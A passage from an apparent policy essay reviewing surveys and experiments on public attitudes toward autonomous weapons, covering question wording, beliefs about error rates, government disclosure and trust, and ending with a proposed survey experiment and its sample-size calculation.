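Support also depends on what rival countries do. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent were in favour. Opinion shifted when people considered that another country might be developing them. *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) examined the same influence among 2,500 Americans, and Jungherr and colleagues cite it as evidence that a sense of competition is associated with greater support. People can change their view for this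 reason without changing what they believe the weapon does.

### Earlier polls

Charli Carpenter's 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans was one of the first on autonomous weapons. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that 55 per cent opposed the weapons, nearly 40 per cent strongly, and 53 per cent supported a new campaign to ban them. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) adds that military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops most of all. The finding about active-duty troops is tentative, because a sample of 1,000 Americans contains few of them, but it counts against the idea that people object only because they know little about military technology.

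In 2015 the Open Roboethics initiative ran an international survey comparing autonomous weapons with remotely operated ones, according to Robohub's *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned* (2015). The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that 71 per cent of respondents would rather their country used remotely operated weapons if it went to war, and 60 per cent would rather be attacked by remotely operated weapons than by autonomous ones. Some respondents apparently cared more about which weapons their own side used than about which were used against them.

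The most widely quoted figures come from Ipsos polls for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In December 2018, Ipsos surveyed 18,795 people in 26 countries and found that 61 per cent opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 22 per cent supported them. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports opposition of 54 per cent in Britain, 52 per cent in the United States and 60 per cent in China. Israelis were evenly split, and 50 per cent of respondents in India were in favour.

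Human Rights Watch (2019), which coordinated the campaign against autonomous weapons, announced that more than three in five people opposed the "development" of these weapons. The Ipsos survey behind the announcement had asked how people felt about their use in war. The announcement went slightly beyond that question, because someone could oppose using a weapon but want their country to develop one as a deterrent.

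Campaigners cite these polls because of the Martens Clause, a passage in the laws of war that refers to "the dictates of public conscience". They argue that the law should forbid autonomous weapons if the public finds them abhorrent. That argument is weaker if people object to imagined weapons rather than the weapons as they are.

When Ipsos asked opponents of autonomous weapons for their reasons in 2020, about 66 per cent said that letting machines decide to kill would "cross a moral line". About 53 per cent thought the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42 per cent worried about technical failures. Respondents could give more than one reason, so the figures do not show how many would still object to a weapon that never malfunctioned.

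### Experiments on context and mistakes

Experiments can address that question better, because researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) disputes the claim that the public simply rejects such weapons. Horowitz varied the military context in an experiment on Americans. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, support was 41 per cent when the weapons were for attack and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61 per cent when they protected American soldiers and were more effective.

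In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter argued that Horowitz had tested only scenarios favourable to the weapons. None of his groups read about machines malfunctioning or slaughtering civilians. She preferred to ask a plain question and let people explain their answers. Horowitz replied on the same blog, in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), that if even favourable scenarios had failed to raise support, this would have been especially strong evidence of opposition. He agreed that researchers should also test unfavourable scenarios.

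Carpenter was right that an experiment with only favourable scenarios cannot show how far support might fall. But asking a question without context is not neutral either, because people supply their own. Her survey measured what Americans thought of the weapons they imagined, and Horowitz showed that people could answer differently when given a different scenario.

#### Hitting the wrong people

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024) tested unfavourable beliefs about autonomous weapons more directly. They cite their own experiment on ethical judgments of these weapons, published in 2022, among the evidence that the public would disapprove of their use. In the new study, 999 Americans read about a United Nations mission against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria, in which a commander had to choose between a drone whose human pilot decides what to hit and one whose computer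 program decides. Respondents said which drone they preferred.

Only 7 per cent of respondents given no information about mistakes chose the autonomous drone. Other groups read that the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, or that the piloted drone was modestly or much more likely to do so. The researchers report the effects as odds ratios. The approximate shares below come from multiplying the baseline odds of 7 to 93 (about 0.075) by each ratio and converting the results to percentages.

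| What respondents read about the risk of mistakes | Odds ratio, compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 | About 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | 10.2 | About 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 (could be chance) | About 66% |

A modest advantage in accuracy was therefore enough to turn the small minority who chose the autonomous drone into a majority. The increase between the first two rows suggests that some people had assumed the autonomous drone would make more mistakes. Another 300 Americans, asked directly, estimated the risk of misidentification at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. Respondents who thought the autonomous drone less risky were more likely to choose it, but those who thought the risks equal still tended to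 prefer the human pilot.

Responsibility for deaths affected people's views less than the legal debate might suggest. Telling people that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths did not raise support for autonomous weapons. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilians killed by the autonomous drone than by the piloted one, but this belief did not predict which drone they chose. Perhaps they doubted that anyone would be held accountable for deaths caused by the piloted drone either.

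Campaigners also argue that automated killing is undignified. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) quotes a warning from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots about reducing people "to data points". Few Americans seem to share this objection. In the survey of 1,037, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between death by a piloted drone and death by an autonomous one, although 41 per cent thought that being killed by a computer program was less ethical. People with stronger concerns about dignity preferred the piloted drone on average, but many set those concerns aside when the piloted drone was less accurate.

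People in other countries share Americans' sensitivity to mistakes. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

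### How the wording of a question matters

Carpenter used her 2013 survey to test whether the phrase "killer robots" causes public hostility to autonomous weapons, as their defenders often claim. She gave half the respondents military jargon and the other half phrases such as "lethal robots" and "killer robots". The difference was within the margin of error, she reported on Duck of Minerva. Young and Carpenter (2018) confirmed the result in a later experiment.

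Survey answers probably depend more on how a question describes the weapon than on what it calls it. Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, point out that the term "autonomous weapons" can refer to drones, robot soldiers or even computer viruses, and that people fill the gaps with imagination. Gallup's term "AI-enabled weapons" could include a missile whose software only helps a pilot aim. If a question doesn't define the weapon, respondents who disagree may be thinking of different machines.

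A survey's definition of autonomous weapons can also mislead respondents. Ipsos told respondents in 2018 that autonomous weapons "would be capable" of selecting and attacking targets independently, unlike "current day 'drones' where humans select and attack targets". But the Harpy, Phalanx and Patriot could already do this. Respondents who trusted the question could have concluded that no such weapons existed yet.

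Now compare that question with the last one in the nine-country study.

| | Ipsos, 2018 | Jungherr and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon | Lethal autonomous weapons that could select and attack targets "without human intervention" | An AI-controlled defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention" |
| The question | How do you feel about their use in war? | How appropriate is this? |
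| Britain's answer | 54% opposed, 21% in favour | Average of 3.89 out of 7 |

A retired British sailor might think Phalanx is a sensible way to protect a ship but dread machines that hunt people through a city. The first question might make her think of the city, and she would oppose the weapons. The term "defence system" in the second might make her think of the ship and answer 5. She would not have changed her mind or contradicted herself.

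Respondents in the 2026 survey also gave answers that seem to conflict. British respondents strongly agreed that, without human control, machines "should never be allowed to make decisions about life and death", with an average rating of 6.13 out of 7. If everyone had applied that principle strictly to the automatic defence system, its average rating of 3.89 should have been much closer to 1. Some respondents may not have noticed the conflict, but others could reasonably think that a commander who switches on a defensive system controls it even if nobody intervenes afterwards. American officials make much the same argument about human judgment.

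People also found the moral statement easier to judge than the defence system. Respondents could choose "cannot assess", and in Britain 934 of the 1,000 respondents rated the statement but only 767 rated the system. In France, 904 rated the statement and 674 rated the system, so a third of the French sample gave the system no rating. Reports that give only the average rating leave out this uncertainty.

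### Films, fiction and the news

Young and Carpenter tested whether science fiction such as *The Terminator* influences public views of autonomous weapons, as many people assume. They asked 1,000 Americans which well-known films and series they had seen, half before asking for their views on the weapons and half afterwards. They report in Good Authority that being reminded of the films first made no significant difference overall. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition.

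The films may not have turned those viewers against the weapons, since people who already worry about technology may enjoy stories about it going wrong. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their opposition. Supporters mostly hoped to save American soldiers' lives, according to another article in Good Authority on Carpenter's research. They hardly ever mentioned that autonomous weapons might commit fewer war crimes, a common argument among specialists.

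In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024), Bode, Huelss and colleagues surveyed just over 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States about four kinds of story about weaponised AI. The surveys took place in December 2022 and January 2023. People were most familiar with stories in which AI gives armies smarter weapons, and most often said that these had influenced them. Stories of machines overthrowing their creators came second in influence everywhere except Japan.

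| | France | India | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did popular culture influence your views on regulation? | 39% yes | 57% yes | 51% unsure | 51% yes |
| Could not say how, when asked to explain | 58% | 50% | 76% | 42% |

The second row casts doubt on the first, because half the Indian respondents could not describe any influence, though 57 per cent had just reported one. People are not good at tracing where their opinions came from, and the researchers acknowledge that the questions required a lot of introspection. They also used the survey to interpret people's answers, not to generalise about whole populations.

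In their written answers, more than a quarter of Indian respondents named works of popular culture, mostly films such as *Robot* and *Ra.One*. Some Japanese respondents mentioned anime, while others dismissed popular culture as fantasy. Across the four countries, people worried about a robot uprising, but also about humans misusing AI and about unreliable machines. Bode and colleagues concluded that the Terminator image might be less influential than many people assume.

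Fiction apparently misled at least one respondent. A French respondent wrote that Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics were "regulations governing the world of robots" and that the military lobby was prepared to violate them. Asimov invented the laws for his stories, though the respondent may not have been serious.

There is less evidence about the influence of the news. In Carpenter's 2013 survey, the people most likely to follow the news were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but they may also have differed from other respondents in many other ways. A Japanese respondent in the four-country survey suspected that the mass media were not yet interested in the subject. Researchers could learn more by asking people what they remember of a particular story, such as the Kargu-2 headlines, and comparing their answers with the original source.

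### False beliefs and moral objections

The surveys include signs of misunderstanding in both directions but do not show how common either is. Judging by a handful of comments, some people probably think the weapons are less advanced than they are. An Indian respondent told Bode and colleagues that using robots in warfare was "unheard of still", which was wrong by January 2023, and some Japanese respondents described weaponised AI as an issue for the future.

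Many more people said they did not know. They were uninformed rather than mistaken, because they had no belief about how a drone works. They may still be easy to mislead, because they know little that would help them judge an official's assurance or a frightening headline.

These surveys do not show that people overestimate the danger of autonomy. The best evidence for it is the survey in which Americans estimated a 55 per cent risk of misidentification for the autonomous drone, but that drone was imaginary, so it had no true error rate to compare with their estimate. People might also overestimate how often real weapons already attack without approval, but none of these surveys measured that.

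Some disapproval of autonomous weapons does not rest on a factual mistake. A person who believes that only humans should kill other humans can know exactly how a Harpy works and still object to it. In the American experiment, about a third of respondents preferred the human pilot even after reading that he was much more likely to hit civilians. Some may have held such a principle, while others may have disbelieved the figures. The experiment cannot separate the two groups, so a third is at best a rough estimate of the share of Americans whom no evidence about accuracy would persuade.

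Approval ratings can also hide how people's values combine with their factual beliefs. Someone may think a person should have to approve every attack, and feel reassured because they wrongly believe the Pentagon requires it. If they learned that it doesn't, their values would stay the same, but they would probably become more opposed to current policy.

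## Whether official statements and disclosure change what people believe

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an official assurance about an autonomous weapon, or a description of how operators use one, misleads people. Researchers would have to show the statement to a random part of a sample and then ask everyone the same factual questions. The available experiments concern drone strikes, secret operations, AI in offices and vaccines, and nearly all measured approval or trust rather than knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence about the misunderstandings that worried Watts.

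Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, came closest to a direct test. In three experiments on a representative sample of Americans, they varied how work was divided between a person and a machine. This made little difference to people's trust in the system's reliability. But as the machine did more, people trusted the operator less and blamed the operator less for civilian deaths. Respondents apparently noticed who was doing what and assigned blame accordingly. If so, a ministry that overstates the operator's role may lead the public to blame a soldier for a choice that software made. The experiments measured support, trust and blame, so they do not show what people believe real weapons can do.

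### Official claims about drone strikes

The Obama administration said its drones "relentlessly target al-Qaeda leadership". Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, noticed that pollsters had built this claim into their questions. The Economist and YouGov, for example, asked whether people approved of using drones to kill "high-level terrorism suspects", although critics doubted that all the targets were terrorists.

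In 2014 she published an experiment in which she varied what people read about harm to civilians and about the strikes' legal authority. She wrote in Good Authority that support was around 52 per cent in the control group, but between 27 and 29 per cent among people who read that some targets might not be combatants or that strikes harmed civilians. Reading doubts about the strikes' legal authority had no statistically significant effect on support.

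So nearly half the support depended on people not having those doubts in mind. But a change of opinion does not show that people became better informed. Charles Dunlap, a law professor, objected to Kreps's wording that strikes had "often caused a number of civilian casualties". Kreps and her colleague Geoffrey Wallace replied in Just Security's *Public Opinion, International Law, and Drone Strikes* that even a low estimate put civilians at about 7 per cent of those killed between 2002 and 2014. Whether that counts as "often" is a matter of judgment. If Kreps had also asked respondents to estimate the share of civilians among the dead, she could have checked whether her text moved their estimates towards or away from the published figures.

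Kreps and Wallace (2016), in *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes*, compared official claims about drone strikes with criticism of them. Their summary for OpenGlobalRights, *International law and US public support for drone strikes*, describes a September 2013 survey of about 2,000 American adults. Some read an argument from the Joint Chiefs of Staff in favour of the strikes, others read criticism from the United Nations or a human rights group, and a baseline group read no argument. The arguments concerned the strikes' military effectiveness, other countries' sovereignty or the protection of civilians.

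The official arguments hardly changed anyone's opinion. Criticism based on sovereignty or civilian protection lowered approval by 6 to 8 per cent, and criticism of the strikes' effectiveness lowered it by about half as much. Respondents still considered the government more credible than its critics.

One explanation is that Americans had been hearing the government's case for years, so hearing it again had no further effect. Another is that negative information affects people more than positive information, whoever provides it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the government always argued for the strikes and the critics always argued against them.

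If familiarity explains the result, an assurance about autonomous weapons might have more effect than the Joint Chiefs did. Many people told pollsters they did not know enough to judge an automatic defence system, and a minister's statement could be the first thing they hear about one.

### Approval of secrecy

A government that says nothing about a latent function also takes a risk, since someone else may reveal it. In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick (2020) used three experiments, each with 1,000 adults, to measure how much Americans mind secrecy. Respondents read that the United States had decided to intervene in an imaginary crisis abroad, such as rebels fighting a dictator. In some versions the government informed the public, and in others it kept the operation completely secret. Respondents rated the decision from 1 to 7, then rated it again after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

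| What was different about the experiment | Effect of secrecy before people knew the outcome | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government sent either troops or money and weapons | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| Some respondents read that over 80% of the public opposed interfering | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| Where the operation was secret, military experts had agreed that secrecy would not affect the outcome | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

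People preferred openness, but they cared much more about success. A ministry is therefore unlikely to get much gratitude for explaining its weapons, and it would probably lose more approval if a drone hit the wrong building than if it stayed silent for years.

The last row suggests that people also consider why a government keeps a secret. Similarly, *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (Myrick, 2023) found that respondents were more willing to accept secret talks that involved sensitive information than talks that a government kept secret to avoid criticism at home. By the same reasoning, voters might be more forgiving of a navy that withheld the speed at which a gun classifies an object as a missile than of one that hid an automatic mode to avoid an argument.

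Everyone in Myrick's experiments on intervention knew about the operation, including the people who read that it was secret. The public usually doesn't know about a real secret operation, so it can't approve or disapprove of it. The experiments therefore show the damage from being found out, not from keeping an operation secret.

Governments can also reveal a secret without officially admitting it. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) compared messages from anonymous officials with attributable ones in two experiments on nationally representative samples. The anonymous messages raised support for covert action more, because people inferred that the policy was working. This is a rare case in which researchers traced a change in support to a factual inference. The inference might be wrong, and it would be hard to hold an anonymous official responsible for it.

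### Disclosing the use of AI

Disclosing the use of AI often reduces trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on trust in professors, analysts, investment funds and others who used AI in their work. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. People trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who did not, whether or not disclosure was compulsory. However, trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI.

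If this applies to armed forces, a ministry that reveals a latent function will lose some trust, but less than if a journalist finds the function in a brochure. A ministry that expects the secret to last might still prefer to stay silent. The comparison is also loose, because a professor who uses AI may seem to be avoiding work, while few people would call a gunner lazy for using an automatic gun.

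The amount of detail may matter too. Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 readers news articles that carried no disclosure about AI, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and found that not every disclosure lowered trust. With so few readers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that studies of advertising have found effects in both directions, and that the experiments it reviews used American, Dutch and British samples.

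Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied public authorities, which are a closer parallel to a defence ministry. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in Britain, who each read three short descriptions of how officials handle taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some descriptions, people did the work. In others, AI did part of it, and the text explained the benefits. Some of the AI descriptions also mentioned a risk, such as the government becoming unable to manage without AI.

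Describing only the benefits of AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also strengthened people's feeling that they were losing control over government decisions, from 4.14 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale. When the text also mentioned dependence on AI, trust fell below its level in the group that read about human officials, and the feeling of lost control rose to 5.43.

Before the main study, the researchers tested their texts on 301 people, and this small test is the closest thing to evidence about factual beliefs. People who read about dependence agreed more strongly, by 1.57 points, that their government "could no longer function effectively without relying on AI systems". The text described a hypothetical arrangement, as the researchers told participants in the main study when it ended. One paragraph therefore changed what people believed about their own country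 without giving any evidence that the belief was true. A paragraph from a defence ministry could presumably also change people's beliefs, making them more or less accurate.

It is less clear how long such changes last. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv assigned more than 1,500 workers to take tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm, and surveyed them weeks later. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports that working for an algorithm made little difference to their views on AI in government, whereas factual information could shift those views significantly. This is encouraging for disclosure, but the workers could have kept their new opinions after forgetting the facts behind them, while a correction about a weapon has lasted only if people still know weeks later what the weapon can do.

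### Accuracy, trust and alarm

Disclosing a latent function could make people's beliefs more accurate, increase their trust in the armed forces or alarm them, and any of these effects could occur without the others. Suppose a ministry announces that its new drone can choose and attack targets by itself, that crews keep this function switched off, and that an operator approves every strike. Whether this makes people more or less alarmed should depend on what they believed before.

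| Belief before the announcement | What the announcement corrects | Likely effect on alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The drone cannot attack without approval | A mistake about capability | Rises |
| The drone already attacks without approval | A mistake about practice | Falls |
| No belief either way | Nothing, but it supplies both facts | Could go either way |

If equal numbers of people held the first two beliefs, average alarm might not change, even though the announcement had corrected everyone. A ministry that looked only at the average would conclude the announcement had achieved nothing.

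Openness can also increase both alarm and trust. One project tested messages about COVID-19 vaccines on more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. According to the resulting article's title, as given in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, openness about the vaccines' negative features "decreases acceptance but increases trust". Similarly, if a ministry admitted its drone's abilities, more people might believe its statements and fewer might want the drone.

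People may also support a technology they do not trust. *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, an American study whose topics included armed drones, found that support for AI exceeded trust in it for some uses and some levels of autonomy. A poll finding support for a weapon would therefore not show that people believed what the ministry had said about it.

An assurance could even raise trust while making beliefs less accurate. For example, if the ministry said only, "An operator approves every strike," a later survey might produce these invented figures.

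| | Before the assurance | After the assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Know that an operator approves every strike | 40% | 80% |
| Know that the drone could attack without approval | 50% | 30% |
| Trust the ministry | 45% | 60% |

The assurance is true, and the average score on the two factual questions has risen from 45 to 55 per cent. But more people are now wrong about what the drone can do, and the ministry has gained trust partly from people who would be surprised by the truth. Researchers who reported only the average score would miss this.

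Research on human oversight of AI makes this plausible, though no experiment has shown it happening with a weapon. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review by psychologists and other researchers, reports that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved. They tend to assume that the person can catch mistakes, explain decisions and take responsibility. The evidence that overseers catch mistakes is much weaker, partly because people have trouble telling a system's right answers from its wrong ones. In the review's example, a hospital has a doctor approve a computer's diagnoses, and patients may trust the diagnoses more even if the doctor's approval has not made them more accurate.

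People who hear that an operator approves every strike may picture someone who can see the target and has time to think. But the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was relying on a misleading symbol on a screen and had about a minute to decide.

### Is disclosure public relations?

Critics could object that a government will disclose whatever makes its weapons look good, and that researchers who urge it to explain more help it advertise. Some of the evidence supports them. The American presentation on mine clearance was meant to show the benefits of autonomy, and the experiments with anonymous officials suggest that selective revelations can win support. Kreps and Wallace advised the government to be open partly for this reason. They wrote in Just Security that because the public considers the government credible, transparency "might also defang some of the criticisms"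 of drone strikes.

A description of the crew's work, unlike a vague assurance, can be proved false. If a navy says that only the captain may authorise automatic fire, a log, an inquiry or a sailor could show that a lieutenant had done so. The navy therefore has a reason to make sure the statement is true, even if a press officer wrote it to improve the navy's image.

This reply depends on somebody being able to check the statement against the records. Most readers cannot inspect a ship's log, and a precise statement may persuade them more than a vague one because it sounds well informed. If nobody with access to the records makes the comparison, detail could make a false account more convincing. Public confirmation from legislators with security clearance would help.

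Accurate details can also mislead if the ministry leaves out what the drone can do without its operator. A disclosure is less likely to be mere advertising if it includes facts the ministry would rather not discuss, such as the latent function or the kinds of mistakes crews have failed to catch.

The objection is therefore strong against assurances and against detailed accounts that omit awkward facts. It is weaker against an account that discloses the latent function, because a true statement can correct a false belief whatever the motive for making it.

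### A test that would answer the question

Researchers could settle much of this with one survey experiment about a weapon they know the truth about. Using a real weapon such as Phalanx would let them study beliefs that people already hold, but its automatic mode is in use rather than latent. They could instead invent a drone and decide the facts themselves, as long as they told participants at the end that it did not exist. Everyone would read the same short description of the drone's size and purpose, and the researchers would randomly assign what else each person read.

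| Group | Additional text |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None about human control |
| Assurance | "People remain in control of this drone at all times." |
| Procedure | "An operator watches the drone's video and approves each attack. The operator can call the drone off until five seconds before impact." |
| Procedure and latent function | The same two sentences, followed by: "The drone can also choose and attack targets without approval. Crews keep this function switched off, and only a senior commander may authorise its use." |

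Participants would then answer factual questions, each of which the researchers would score separately:

1. Could the drone attack without a person's approval? (Yes.)
2. Do crews currently let it do so? (No.)
3. Can the operator call off an attack at any moment before impact? (No.)

The answers need a "don't know" option. Without one, people who guessed would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, and the researchers could not distinguish ignorance from a false belief. For the first question, the most revealing figure would be the share of people who confidently answer "no". If that share were higher after the assurance than after no text, the assurance would have created a misunderstanding. If it were also higher after the procedure, describing the operator's work but not the weapon's abilities, as a ministry might in response to Watts, would have created one too.

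Separate questions would measure trust in the ministry, worry about the drone and support for buying it. For trust, the researchers could adapt a question from the OECD's 2025 survey, described in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector*. The question is about how likely government agencies are to keep human oversight and final authority in critical areas when they use AI. It measures what people expect in the future, so it could not replace the factual questions.

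#### How many people it would need

Suppose that half of the people who read nothing answer a question correctly, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting an effect that does not exist, which corresponds to the value 1.96 in the standard formula. They also want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which corresponds to 0.84. The number of people in each group is then:

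(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² = 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 385

The middle term reflects how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance, and the last is the square of the difference. Detecting a fall from 50 to 40 per cent would require the same number of people, so the experiment could also detect harm from an assurance. Other aims would require more people.

| Aim | People per group | Total for four groups |
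|---|---|---|
| Detect a change from 50% to 60% in one comparison | 385 | 1,540 |
| The same, with a stricter threshold because there are three comparisons | 513 | 2,052 |
| Detect a change from 50% to 55% in one comparison | 1,562 | 6,248 |
| Detect a change from 50% to 60% in a later survey, if 30% of people drop out first | 550 | 2,200 |

The stricter threshold reduces the risk of false positives. With three comparisons at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 15 per cent.

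Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, and cost does not explain why, because even the largest of these samples is smaller than that of the nine-country survey of attitudes to military AI. Wuttke and colleagues provide a good model for the rest of the work. They published their hypotheses and analysis code before collecting data, used a simulation to choose their sample size, and tested whether people understood the texts.

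The test would be more realistic if the researchers questioned participants again a few weeks later to see what they remembered, then showed half of each group a news story revealing that the drone can choose its own targets. If trust fell most among those who had read only the assurance, ministries would have a selfish reason to disclose the function before the press reported it.

The other addition would measure whether people choose to read the description at all. Wuttke and colleagues stopped participants from moving to the next page for 30 seconds, which made them more likely to read the text, but newspaper readers face no such delay. The researchers could give some participants a page of headlines and let them choose whether to open the story about the drone. Even if the description corrected everyone who read it, it would do little for public understanding if only one person in twenty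 opened the story.
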